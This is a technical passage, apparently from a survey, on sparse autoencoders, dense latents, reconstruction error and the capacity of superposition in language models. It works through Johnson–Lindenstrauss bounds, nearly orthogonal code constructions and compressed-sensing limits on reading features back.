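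To imitate real text, Korznikov and colleagues then varied how often each feature appeared, from about 1 in 16 vectors to 1 in 316,000. Each of the four types now explained 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features and the other three found 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common features.

An autoencoder can reconstruct most of the variance while missing most features because some features are active far more often than others. In this distribution, the most common 8% of features produce about 55% of all activations, and the rarest 57% produce only 1.4%. If those rare features were the ones TopK missed, their absence accounts for little of the 29% of variance that its reconstruction left out. Most of that error must have come from slightly wrong directions and from mistakes about which features were active and how strongly. An autoencoder can therefore leave a large error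 even on data made up only of sparse features.

The test may involve more interference than a real residual stream does. With 20 active features of strength 1 in 100 dimensions, the interference in a linear readout has a standard deviation of about 0.44. For 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions, it would be 0.16.

### Controls with random directions and random models

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with versions that could learn much less. One kept its dictionary directions fixed at random values, and another fixed the weights that determine which inputs activate each latent. A third, less restricted version let each direction change but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model whose activation vectors contain 2,304 numbers.

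| Measure | Trained autoencoder | Restricted version |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of latents | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting concepts from a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The interpretability score measures how well a language model can predict a latent's activity from a written description of it. On all four measures, the restricted versions came close to the trained autoencoders, so high scores don't show that an autoencoder has found the model's features.

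However, the comparison is less damaging than the word "random" suggests, because the explained variance of 0.79 comes from the mild version. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that point, so training can move it well toward a feature without leaving the permitted region.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also shows how strongly the bit count depends on the number of active latents the designer chooses. For Llama-3-8B, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with 131,072 latents, of which between 80 and 320 were active at a time. Identifying the active set takes at most 965 bits with 80 active latents and 3,233 bits with 320, although the activations are the same.

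In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder. They trained autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. In many settings, especially with the larger models, latents from the random copies were about as interpretable as those from the trained models, and the reconstructions were similarly accurate. Interpretability fell to about chance in a control where they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding.

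A likely reason is that a transformer's input is already sparse. Each token's embedding has one active feature, out of about 50,000 in Pythia, even if the embedding matrix is random. Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers largely preserve this sparse structure or even add to it. An autoencoder trained on a random model could then recover real sparse features that nobody trained the model to represent.

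Latents in the random models tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, while the later layers of the trained models had latents that responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. Standard scores don't capture this difference, but it is evidence that training adds a new kind of sparse feature.

Comparing probes on latents with probes on raw activations could show what an autoencoder loses. The autoencoder's nonlinear step can give a linear probe more usable information, but the probe can also get less if the concept lies partly in the reconstruction error. If both probes have enough training data and the one on all the latents does worse, the autoencoder has discarded some linearly readable information. Korznikov and colleagues list several studies in which autoencoders generalised poorly or did badly on practical tasks. These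 results are a reason to doubt the autoencoders, but they don't show that the model's own code is dense.

### Latents that are active on many tokens

Sparse autoencoders are trained to activate few latents on each token, but some latents are active on a large share of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) calls a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. This definition describes one latent across many tokens, so an autoencoder can have some dense latents and still activate only a few latents on each token.

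Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents are artefacts of training. They identified the subspace spanned by the dense latents of an autoencoder for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed it from the activations, and trained a new autoencoder on the rest. The new autoencoder had very few dense latents, but many still appeared when they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of other latents. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

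The experiment shows that these latents depend on something in the activations, but not that the model uses it, because a few directions of high-variance noise would give the same result.

Many dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, as we would expect if the model has a quantity that can be positive or negative. An autoencoder's strengths can't go below zero, so it needs one latent for each sign, and one of the two is active most of the time. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, had proposed a different explanation for opposing pairs in GPT-2 Small. The less active latent in each pair seemed uninterpretable to them, and they conjectured that it was a training failure that cancelled out false activations of the other. The geometry fits both explanations, so deciding between them requires interventions.

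Sun and colleagues ran such interventions on pairs in the middle layers, where the active latent often switches when the topic changes. They pushed the activations towards one latent or the other and had a language model judge which latent's typical text the continuation resembled. The judge rated 2–5% of cases unclear when given examples from the same passage, and 53–80% when given examples from other passages. The directions therefore affect what the model writes, but their meaning seems to depend on the passage, so a probe with one fixed label would miss this information.

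Other dense latents have simpler roles. Some track the position in a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. In layer 25, about 20% promote or suppress next tokens that begin with a particular letter. A further 40% lie largely in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. At least some of these control the model's confidence. A larger component in such a direction makes the vector longer, so normalisation shrinks the other components. This moves the logits closer together, which raises the entropy of the distribution without favouring any token. Removing one such pair of latents lowered the entropy, and the effect was much weaker when the researchers held the normalisation factor fixed.

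Dense latents are thus partly real signals that the model uses, though Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of them. The percentages they report imply about 105 dense latents among the 16,384 in layer 25. Even at 2 bits each, these would hold only 210 bits, far less than a dense code over the whole vector would.

### Features with several dimensions

Some features may need more than one direction. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites earlier work that found circular representations in Mistral and Llama models. Suppose a model represents the days of the week as seven equally spaced points on a circle. Two numbers specify the day, and both are usually nonzero. An autoencoder could represent the same circle with seven latents, one for each day, with only one active at a time.

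The model can be described as having either a single two-dimensional feature with a dense code or seven sparse features, and both descriptions carry at most log₂ 7, or 2.8 bits. If the circle represented a continuous quantity, such as an angle, a larger dictionary could divide it into ever more latents. Part of the growth in the number of latents may therefore come from dividing the same features more finely, which adds no new information about the text.

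### How many dimensions the activations occupy

Principal component analysis is the usual way to test the fourth kind of sparsity. It finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the activations vary along them, and the variance along each direction is called an eigenvalue. Marshall and Kirchner found that the eigenvalues often roughly follow a power law, in which the i-th largest is proportional to i raised to a negative exponent. In an image network, the exponent was slightly below −1 in the early layers, above −1 in the middle and −1 or lower at the end. In the one language model they tested, the exponent stayed above −1 at every depth, so the variance was spread over more directions.

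Even when variance follows an exact power law, the number of dimensions depends on how it is measured. For a vector of 4,096 numbers and an exponent of −1, the ten largest components account for 33% of the variance, but reaching 90% takes about 1,680. Another common measure, the participation ratio, is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares, which here is 48. With an exponent of −0.7, reaching 90% takes about 2,960 components, and the participation ratio is about 470.

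Such estimates also can't distinguish a sparse code from a dense one. The rotated one-hot vector has equal variance in every direction (except one, which subtracting the mean removes), just as 4,096 independent features would. A large linear dimension doesn't rule out a simple underlying shape either. A single changing quantity could trace a curve that bends through all 4,096 dimensions, and the curve's intrinsic dimension, the number of quantities needed to specify a point on it, would be one.

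For task-relevant information, the number of directions that affect the output matters more than the number along which activations vary. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) estimates the number that affect the output from how strongly the output responds to small changes in each direction, averaged over inputs. The paper compares seven autoencoder dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Between the smallest dictionary, with 16,384 latents, and the largest, with 1,048,576, its measure of what the latents represent grew 15.6-fold, while its measure of their causal influence grew only 4.35-fold.

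Many of the added latents may therefore describe variation that hardly affects the output. However, averaging over inputs can understate the importance of rare features, because a latent that matters greatly on one token in a million has almost no average effect.

### What reconstruction leaves out

The most commonly cited evidence for dense information is the part of the activation that autoencoders fail to reconstruct. Gao and colleagues found that this reconstruction error falls as dictionaries grow, but seems to approach a limit above zero. They speculated that activations might have a component with a denser structure than ordinary autoencoder features, such as Gaussian noise.

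Engels and colleagues examined the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They collected about 247,000 activation vectors and fitted linear maps to predict each error from the original activation. In most layers, a linear probe explained 70–95% of the variation in the error's squared length. Linear maps predicted the whole error vector less well, explaining 15–72% of its variance, depending on the autoencoder.

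This splits the error into a linear part, which such a map can predict, and a nonlinear part, which it can't. In the middle layers, the linear part shrank as dictionaries grew, while the nonlinear part stayed nearly constant for a given number of active latents. A new autoencoder trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear part, and its latents were somewhat less interpretable.

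Linear predictability alone doesn't show what the error contains. Rare features missing from the dictionary would be linearly predictable, but so would noise in directions the dictionary doesn't cover.

Engels and colleagues also found that a linear probe could predict the squared length of the whole activation almost perfectly, and took this as support for the view that activations are sums of one-dimensional features. If the features are nearly perpendicular and each is either off or on at a fixed strength cᵢ, the squared length is roughly the sum of cᵢ² over the active features. A probe that weights each direction φᵢ by cᵢ gives the same sum. No linear probe could predict the squared length of dense Gaussian activations centred on zero. But if the squared length of the average activation is five times the total variance, a linear probe explains 91% of the variation even when the rest of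 the activation is dense Gaussian noise, so the test is weak evidence for sparsity.

A better method of choosing the active latents lowered the unexplained variance by only 3–5% and hardly changed the nonlinear part, but the autoencoder's reconstruction predicted half of the variance in the nonlinear part. Engels and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the error is defined using the reconstruction. The nonlinear part could still come largely from the autoencoder's errors on features it has already learned.

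### A small share of the variance with a large effect

Variance is also a poor measure of how much a component matters to a task. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) looks for the part of the residual stream that holds concepts a model could put into words. It mostly studies Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each vocabulary token, the method computes a direction that shows how a small change in the activation would affect the model's tendency to produce that token, now or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. It then approximates each activation as a sparse sum of these directions, and the paper calls this component the J-space.

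In the middle layers, about 25 directions were typically active above the level of a random control, and they explained at most 10% of the activation's variance beyond what random directions could explain. For vectors that represent a single concept, such as a sport or an animal, the median share was 6–7%.

The J-space components, about 7% of the variance, had most of the effect when the model named a concept. The researchers prompted the model to think of an item in a category, then replaced the item's vector with that of another item. Swapping only the J-space components put the new item among the five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest of the variance at equal strength.

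Removing the ten strongest directions at each position, across a wide range of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step reasoning problems to nearly zero but barely affected sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions. The information for sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions must therefore lie largely outside the removed directions, in the other 90% of the variance. Part of that variance is sparse rather than dense, consisting of autoencoder latents for syntax and similar bookkeeping.

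If the vocabulary had 128,256 tokens, as in Llama-3.1-8B, identifying 25 active directions would take at most 340 bits. The real number is probably much lower, because related directions tend to be active together. When the model read a list of animals, nearly all 80 animal words appeared in the J-space within the first few items, including words it hadn't read yet. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words it had already read were present at a time, and one or two in any single layer.

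### Three explanations for the remainder

The unexplained part of an activation could be dense task-relevant information, noise, or a large number of rare features. Because the forward pass is deterministic, "noise" here means variation that later computation doesn't use for the task. Capacity depends heavily on which explanation is right. Suppose an autoencoder explains 85% of the variance and the other 15% is a Gaussian signal spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates. If the later layers tolerate noise equal to 1% of the variance, the remainder has a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 and could carry 8,192 bits, over four times as much as a sparse code with 100 active features out of a million and 4-bit strengths.

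If the remainder were noise, the sparse code would hold nearly all the usable information. If it consisted of rare features, the dictionary would have to grow, but the number of bits would rise slowly. Expanding the dictionary from one million to ten million features, with 100 active, adds 332 bits.

Two experiments together could distinguish these cases. In the first, researchers replace the remainder at one position with the remainder from another input and measure how much worse the model does on the task. In the second, they repeat this with larger and larger dictionaries.

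| Content of the remainder | Effect of replacing it | Effect with larger dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | None | None |
| Rare features | Worse on tokens where they are active | Shrinks as the dictionary includes them |
| Dense information | Worse on most tokens | Levels off above zero |

The second experiment is necessary because rare features can also affect most tokens. If a million features are each active on one token in 100,000, the average token has ten active features. The replacement has to come from a real activation, because an unnatural vector could disrupt the model even if the missing part carried no information. Engels and colleagues describe a case where the choice of control changed the result. Reconstruction errors at first seemed more harmful than random changes of the same size, but later studies found no such difference when the random change pointed from one real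 activation towards another.

Engels and colleagues ran a partial version of this test on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They replaced the activation with its reconstruction, then added back either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error. Each part restored the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size. This is evidence that neither part is pure noise, though adding back any of the true error also makes the vector more like a natural activation.

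Larger dictionaries reduce the linear part of the error, so rare features probably account for some of it. Extrapolation suggests that some linear error would remain even in very large dictionaries, and dense subspaces like those that Sun and colleagues found are a plausible source. The nonlinear part is harder to explain. It does not shrink as dictionaries grow, which is consistent with dense information, but Korznikov and colleagues found with artificial data that autoencoders can leave a large error where no dense information exists. Running the replacement test on artificial activations, with and without a dense component of known size, would show how much constant error the autoencoder itself produces.

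## The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma and nearly orthogonal directions

The bit counts for sparse codes are based on the assumption that a million feature directions fit into 4,096 dimensions with tolerably small overlaps. In discussions of superposition, the usual justification is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, published by William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss in 1984. The lemma concerns mapping a set of points into fewer dimensions while roughly preserving the distances between them. It implies indirectly that many nearly orthogonal (nearly perpendicular) directions exist, but other arguments guarantee far more of them at the widths of real models.

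### The lemma and its proof

Take any n points, in a space of any dimension, and an error δ between 0 and 1/2. The lemma guarantees a linear map L to d dimensions, with d of order log(n)/δ², such that every two of the points, x and y, satisfy

(1 − δ)‖x − y‖² ≤ ‖Lx − Ly‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x − y‖².

Here δ is an error in squared distances, and the tolerance ε will be the largest absolute inner product allowed between two unit vectors. Using plain distances instead of squared ones changes only the constant in front of log(n)/δ².

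The original dimension doesn't appear in the formula. *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors* (Luisto, 2025) gives the example of 10,000 images with a million pixels each. With an error of 10% and a commonly quoted constant of 8, about 7,400 dimensions are enough. Ten million images need only about 12,900.

The standard proof chooses the map at random, independently of the points. The map is a matrix of independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/d. It multiplies the squared distance between two given points by a random factor with mean 1 and standard deviation √(2/d). For d = 4,096, the standard deviation is 0.022, so a 10% error is more than four standard deviations from the mean. In general, the probability of an error above δ is at most 2exp(−cdδ²) for some constant c.

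There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of points. By the union bound, the probability that the matrix fails on at least one pair is at most the sum of the failure probabilities for each pair. If that sum is below 1, some matrix must work for every pair. The number of pairs grows as n², but each pair's failure probability falls exponentially with d, so d only has to grow in proportion to log n.

This argument requires a finite set of points, fixed before the matrix is drawn. A linear map to fewer dimensions sends some nonzero vectors to zero, so it cannot preserve all distances in the original space.

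### Lower bounds on dimensions and on bits

Noga Alon proved in 2003 that some sets of n points need at least order log(n)/(δ² log(1/δ)) dimensions, whatever map is used. This left a gap of a factor of log(1/δ) between his result and the lemma's upper bound. Larsen and Nelson closed the gap for linear maps in *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma is optimal for linear dimensionality reduction* (2014), and for all maps and nearly all values of δ in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma* (2016).

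The remaining cases have very small errors. *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma* (Jain, 2026) proves that order log(2 + δ²n)/δ² dimensions are always enough, which matches the known lower bound. For a million points and an error of 1%, this reduces the logarithm from 13.8 to 4.6. Jain's map is chosen to fit the points, unlike the random matrix. It halves the dimension repeatedly, and the errors from the halvings add up to a small total.

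The proof in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma* effectively uses a sparse code. Let e₁, …, e_N be perpendicular unit vectors, and let y be the sum of k of them, rescaled to length 1. The inner product of y with eⱼ is 1/√k if eⱼ is part of the sum and zero otherwise. If δ is 1/(16√k), the map changes each inner product by at most a quarter of 1/√k, so the k vectors in the sum can still be identified after compression. Specifying them takes log₂ C(N, k) bits. Larsen and Nelson show that, once the compressed e-vectors are known, order d bits are enough to record the compressed y precisely enough to identify the k vectors. If d were much smaller than log₂ C(N, k), there would be too few possible records for all the choices.

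The number of dimensions doesn't measure information, since each coordinate is a real number with unlimited digits. Alon and Klartag (2016), in *Optimal compression of approximate inner products and dimension reduction*, count the bits needed in a file from which a reader can recover the squared distance between any two of n points, each of length at most 1, to within an absolute error of δ. In high dimensions, the worst sets of points need at least order log(2 + δ²n)/δ² bits per point, and Jain proves that this is also enough. The expression is the same as for the number of dimensions, so a constant number of bits per dimension suffices. Rounding each compressed point would take about log(1/δ) times as many bits.

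This bound applies to the number of bits needed to describe where each point lies relative to all the others. For a million points and an error of 0.1, the expression comes to 921 bits per point, times an unspecified constant. Identifying one of the million points takes only 20 bits. For feature directions, the description of relative positions is part of the weights, not of the activation, so the theorem doesn't bound the information in an activation.

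### From distances to directions

To get nearly orthogonal directions from the lemma, start with M perpendicular unit vectors in a space of M dimensions, add the origin to the set, and apply the map. Because the origin is in the set, the map also preserves the vectors' lengths. Lengths and distances together determine inner products:

2⟨Lx, Ly⟩ = ‖Lx‖² + ‖Ly‖² − ‖Lx − Ly‖².

For two perpendicular unit vectors, each of the first two terms is at most 1 + δ, and the last is at least 2(1 − δ). The inner product is therefore at most 2δ and, by the same reasoning, at least −2δ. Rescaling the compressed vectors to length 1 raises the limit on the size of their inner product to 2δ/(1 − δ), as Svozil (2026) shows in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*. Since d only has to grow with the logarithm of M, the number of directions can grow exponentially with d.

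At realistic widths this guarantee is very weak. With the constant of 8, it guarantees 67 directions in 4,096 dimensions at an overlap of 0.2, and two at an overlap of 0.1. In 768 dimensions, Luisto's calculation guarantees 13 directions with overlaps of about a third, although 768 exactly perpendicular ones exist. These numbers are so low because the lemma establishes a much stronger property, that the distances within any set of points are approximately preserved.

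A direct argument does much better. Give each of M vectors d random coordinates, each +1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability. The inner product of two such vectors is the average of d random signs. Skorski (2020), in *Simple Analysis of Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform under Neuroscience Constraints*, derives the kind of tail bound that applies to such averages. With a factor of 2 to cover both signs, which the lemma there leaves out, the probability of an overlap above ε is at most 2exp(−dε²/2). There are fewer than M²/2 pairs, so by the union bound a suitable set exists whenever

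M ≤ exp(dε²/4).

Each vector in the set is in effect a string of bits, so the set is a binary code. An overlap of at most 0.1 means that any two codewords differ in 45% to 55% of their bits.

For d = 4,096, the formula guarantees about 13 directions at ε = 0.05, 28,000 at 0.1 and 6 × 10¹⁷ at 0.2. These are minimums, and the coordinate axes already provide 4,096 directions with no overlap. The formula is therefore useful only at overlaps above 0.09, where it guarantees more than 4,096.

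### Better constructions and true ceilings

Larsen and Nelson point out that Reed–Solomon error-correcting codes yield a larger set of nearly orthogonal vectors than the lemma does when the allowed overlap is small. A width of 4,096 suits one such construction because 4,096 is 64 × 64. We divide the coordinates into 64 blocks of 64, then label both the blocks and the positions within each block with the elements of a 64-element number system in which addition, subtraction, multiplication and division all work.

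Each polynomial p with r coefficients from this system defines a vector. In block a, the coordinate at position p(a) is 1/8 and the others are zero, so the vector has 64 nonzero coordinates and length 1. Two different polynomials agree at no more than r − 1 of the 64 elements, so the overlap of their vectors is at most (r − 1)/64. There are 64ʳ such polynomials, so r = 4 gives 16.8 million directions whose overlaps are at most 0.047.

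The table compares these guarantees with a ceiling on the number of directions in 4,096 dimensions.

| Largest overlap ε | Lemma, constant 8 | Random signs | Reed–Solomon | Welch ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 13 | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 4 × 10⁶⁷ |
| 0.1 | 2 | 28,000 | 4.4 × 10¹² | 10²²⁰ |
| 0.2 | 67 | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 3 × 10²³ | 10⁶⁵³ |

Random signs overtake this Reed–Solomon construction at an overlap of about 0.26.

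The ceiling comes from Lloyd Welch's bound of 1974. Consider the M × M table of inner products between all the directions. As a matrix, it has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, and they add up to M, so their squares add up to at least M²/d. The squares of all the entries have the same total. The diagonal entries, which are all 1, account for M of it, and spreading the rest over the other M(M − 1) entries gives

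ε² ≥ (M − d)/(d(M − 1)).

In 4,096 dimensions, an overlap limit of 0.01 therefore allows at most 6,936 directions, less than twice the number of perpendicular ones. Above 1/√d, which is 1/64 or 0.016, this inequality allows any number of directions. Welch's general version applies the same argument to the q-th powers of the inner products:

ε^(2q) ≥ (M/C(d + q − 1, q) − 1)/(M − 1).

The ceilings in the table use the best value of q for each overlap. Luisto also calculates ceilings by comparing surface areas on a sphere, but these are higher. At an overlap of zero in 4,096 dimensions, this method gives a ceiling of 10⁶¹⁸ directions, while the true maximum is 4,096.

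For a fixed overlap and a very large width, Grigory Kabatiansky and Vladimir Levenshtein proved a much lower ceiling in 1978. When ε is small, its main term is

log₂ M ≤ (dε²/4) log₂(4e/ε²).

This would give about 10³¹ at an overlap of 0.1, but the full bound has further terms that matter at a width of 4,096. At an overlap of 1/32, the main term gives about 11,000 directions, while the Reed–Solomon construction with r = 3 has 262,144. The main term is still useful for describing growth. For ε = 0.1 and large widths, the logarithm of the true maximum is between one and about seven times dε²/4, so the number of directions grows exponentially with width, but the exact rate is unknown.

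### An estimate for Llama 2 7B

Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, applies the lemma to Llama 2 7B, a trained model with a width of 4,096 and 32,000 token embeddings. Guha sets the tolerance ε to the mean plus two standard deviations of the cosine similarity across all pairs of token embeddings, which is 0.0645. The formula exp(dε²/8) then gives 8.4 directions. Replacing 8 with 3.029, a constant fitted to random vectors, gives 277. Both numbers are far below 32,000, so Guha concludes that the assumption of random vectors must be wrong and that training has produced much tighter arrangements.

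This diagnosis is wrong, because the calculation would produce the same contradiction even for random vectors. In 4,096 dimensions, the similarities of random vectors have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/64, so Guha's ε would be 0.031. The formula would then give fewer than two directions, whether there were 32,000 random vectors or 32 million.

The contradiction arises because the formula's ε is a limit on every pair, whereas many pairs exceed the mean plus two standard deviations. If the similarities are roughly normal, about 12 million of the 512 million pairs of tokens exceed 0.0645. Guha chose the threshold to exclude pairs such as "cat" and "Cat", which are similar for good reason. According to Guha's fit, the largest overlap among 32,000 random vectors would be about 0.088. By the measure the paper uses instead, the trained embeddings overlap more than random vectors.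 The paper also treats the number of directions the formula guarantees as a maximum, and the formula's constant of 8 applies to errors in distance. For overlaps, the lemma would not guarantee any directions at 0.0645.

Guha is right that optimisation can beat random placement. The paper used gradient descent to reduce the largest overlap in sets of up to 32,000 vectors. The results fit the formula

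M ≤ d exp(dε²/1.293)

well, and it implies that 32,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions can have overlaps of no more than about 0.025. For 8,000 vectors in 2,048 dimensions, Guha's fits give 0.12 for random vectors and 0.029 for optimised ones. Luisto's best search reached 0.0525 for the same numbers, so the result depends heavily on the optimiser, and Welch's bound rules out anything below 0.019.

The replacement estimate for Llama 2 7B is 40 million directions, more than a thousand times the largest set that Guha optimised. It comes from a version of the formula with four fitted parameters. The one-parameter version above gives 2.2 billion. Both versions match the data almost perfectly, so we can't tell from the data which one to extrapolate.

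The 40 million that the paper calls an upper bound can't be one, because the Reed–Solomon construction with r = 5 gives 1.07 billion directions in 4,096 dimensions with overlaps of at most 0.0625. The paper's estimate for Llama-3.1-8B, 6.4 million directions at an ε of 0.055, is also too low to be an upper bound, since r = 4 gives 16.8 million.

Guha acknowledges that the threshold is a heuristic, that small changes in ε shift the result by orders of magnitude, and that embeddings may not be representative of features. Guha therefore recommends using the estimates only to compare models. But Llama-3.1-8B and Llama 2 7B have the same width, and the estimated capacity of Llama 2 7B is six times as high only because its token embeddings are more similar to each other. Similarity between embeddings doesn't measure how much interference a model can tolerate, so even this comparison has little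 meaning.

### What the lemma leaves open

The lemma applies the same limit ε to every pair of points, but a model doesn't have to. Svozil notes that an overlap between two features may do little harm if the model never has to read them together. A network could therefore give large overlaps to features that rarely occur together and small ones to features that often do.

It is also unclear which points the lemma should apply to. If the points are feature directions, a million features give a million points. But a layer receives sums of active features, and with 200 features active out of a million, there are about 2²⁷⁴⁰ possible sums, even if every active feature has the same strength. Applying the lemma to all of these sums would require more than 60,000 dimensions at an error of 50%. Results from compressed sensing, which exploit sparsity, are better suited to these sums.

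Whether training finds a good arrangement has to be measured. Most available measurements are of token embeddings, which are far from orthogonal in many models. In GPT-2, Luisto found an average similarity of 0.27 between tokens. A single direction shared by all tokens would produce this average if it accounted for 27% of each embedding's squared length, and the remaining parts could still be nearly perpendicular. An embedding may also combine several features, so similar embeddings don't imply similar feature directions.

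Finally, a limit on the overlap between each pair of features only loosely limits the total interference when many features are active at once. With 100 active features of equal strength and overlaps of up to 0.1, the interference in a linear readout could reach 9.9 times the strength of the feature being read. If the overlaps are like those of random vectors, however, Svozil's formula √((k − 1)/d) gives the typical error of 0.16 mentioned earlier.

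A set of directions with a smaller maximum overlap can still produce more interference. The Reed–Solomon construction has a smaller maximum overlap than random signs, but its overlaps are never negative, so they can't cancel. Two of its vectors overlap by 1/64 on average, and with 100 active features the interference averages about 1.5, ten times the typical error for random signs. If the number of active features is known, this average can be subtracted, which leaves about the same error as for random signs. The number of features a model can read back therefore depends on the readout method as well as the directions.

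## Reading many features back from one vector

Spreading feature directions as far apart as possible doesn't guarantee that a reader can tell which features are active. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example with three directions in a plane, 120° apart. If all three features are active at equal strength, their directions sum to zero, so no reader can distinguish this case from one in which no feature is active.

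Most combinations aren't this bad, but each active feature adds interference to the readouts of all the others. The number of features that can be active at once depends on the readout method and on whether it has to work on every input or only on typical ones.

### Two definitions of recovery

Suppose an activation vector h is exactly a weighted sum of m feature directions, where every strength αᵢ is between −1 and 1 and at most k are nonzero. A decoder takes h and estimates every strength. It recovers the features to within a tolerance ε if, for every possible set of k active features, each estimate is within ε of the true strength.

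A linear readout estimates each feature with one inner product between h and a fixed probe vector, while an arbitrary decoder can compute its estimates in any way. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, point out that people often treat linear representation (h is a weighted sum of directions) and linear accessibility (linear readouts recover the strengths) as the same claim, although the second is stronger.

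Shi and colleagues illustrate the difference with two features that share a single dimension, so that h = α₁ − α₂. Each feature is either on (1) or off (0), and is on 1% of the time, independently of the other. A decoder that reads positive values as feature 1 and negative values as feature 2 is wrong only when both are on, and it explains 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear readout explains 50%, however rare the features are. A linear probe can therefore do badly on a feature that the vector represents almost perfectly.

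### Compressed sensing

Compressed sensing studies how to reconstruct a sparse list of numbers from a few linear measurements. Here the list is the m feature strengths, and the measurements are the d coordinates of h. Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao, David Donoho and others proved around 2006 that on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions are enough to recover any k active features exactly, if the feature directions are suitable. Random directions are suitable with high probability.

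With more features than dimensions, many lists of feature strengths produce the same h. The standard decoder, ℓ1 minimisation, picks the list with the smallest sum of absolute values. Suppose three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and h is (0.6, 0.8). This could be feature 3 at strength 1, or feature 1 at 0.6 and feature 2 at 0.8. The sums are 1 and 1.4, so the decoder picks feature 3 alone, which is also the sparser explanation. Linear readouts along the three directions would give 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

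The method fails if too many features are active. If features 1 and 2 both have strength 1, h is (1, 1), and the sum of the strengths is 2. Feature 3 at 1.25 and feature 1 at 0.25 give the same vector with a sum of 1.5, so the decoder picks the wrong pair.

Donoho and Tanner (2005), in *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension*, calculated how many dimensions ℓ1 minimisation needs with random Gaussian directions. For typical sets of active features, the requirement is

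d ≥ 2k ln(m/d),

which is about 1,300 dimensions for a million features with 100 active. To recover every possible active set, it is d ≥ 2ek ln(m/(d√π)), or about 2,900. Both formulas are limits for very large problems, and the second is somewhat too optimistic at realistic sizes.

Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 dimensions would be enough in either case. By the first formula, they would allow typical active sets of up to about 370 features. The sparse code that could match a dense code at 2 bits per coordinate has 500 active features, which would be too many for this decoder.

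In principle, far fewer dimensions are enough. Donoho and Tanner note that 2k + 1 random measurements, or 201 in this example, determine the strengths. However, finding the strengths could mean searching some 2¹⁴⁶⁸ possible active sets, and the measurements would have to be extremely precise. ℓ1 minimisation avoids this search but still requires solving an optimisation problem for every vector. A transformer layer, by contrast, starts by multiplying its input by a fixed matrix, which amounts to a set of linear readouts.

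### Linear readout for every active set

For linear readouts, Garg and colleagues prove that order k² log m dimensions are enough and that order k² log(m/k)/log k are necessary, with constants that depend on the tolerance ε. Doubling k, the number of active features, therefore requires almost four times as many dimensions, compared with about twice as many for ℓ1 minimisation.

The proof of the upper bound uses the same unit vector to represent a feature and to probe for it. If every pair of vectors overlaps by less than ε/k, then k active features together contribute an error of less than ε to any readout, even if all their contributions have the same sign. By the union-bound argument in the previous section, m random sign vectors have overlaps below a limit μ when d is about 4 ln(m)/μ². With k = 100 and ε = 0.5, the limit is 0.005, and the formula gives 4 × 13.8/0.000025, or about 2.2 million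 dimensions, for a million features.

This guarantee doesn't help in the example, because a million dimensions would be enough to give every feature its own perpendicular direction. The Reed–Solomon construction does much better. With a number system of 401 elements and three coefficients per polynomial, it gives 64 million directions in about 161,000 (401²) dimensions, with overlaps of at most 2/401, just under 0.005.

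The lower bound is harder to prove because the probe vectors can differ from the representation vectors. Garg and colleagues consider the m × m table of inner products between every probe vector and every representation vector. Its rank is at most d, and its diagonal entries are close to 1. A theorem by Alon says that an n × n table with ones on the diagonal and all other entries smaller than μ has rank at least of order log(n)/(μ² log(1/μ)). A table of low rank must therefore have at least one large entry off the diagonal, which means that one feature interferes strongly with another's probe. A single such pair isn't enough to break the tolerance, so the proof continues as follows:

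1. Assume that d is below the claimed bound, and take any group of m/(4k + 1) features. Alon's theorem applies to the group's part of the table, so every group of this size contains a pair with interference above ε/k.
2. Draw a graph with a point for each feature and a line between the two features of each such pair. Turán's theorem gives the smallest number of lines a graph can have if every group of this size contains one. With that many lines, at least one probe must receive interference above ε/k from 2k different features.
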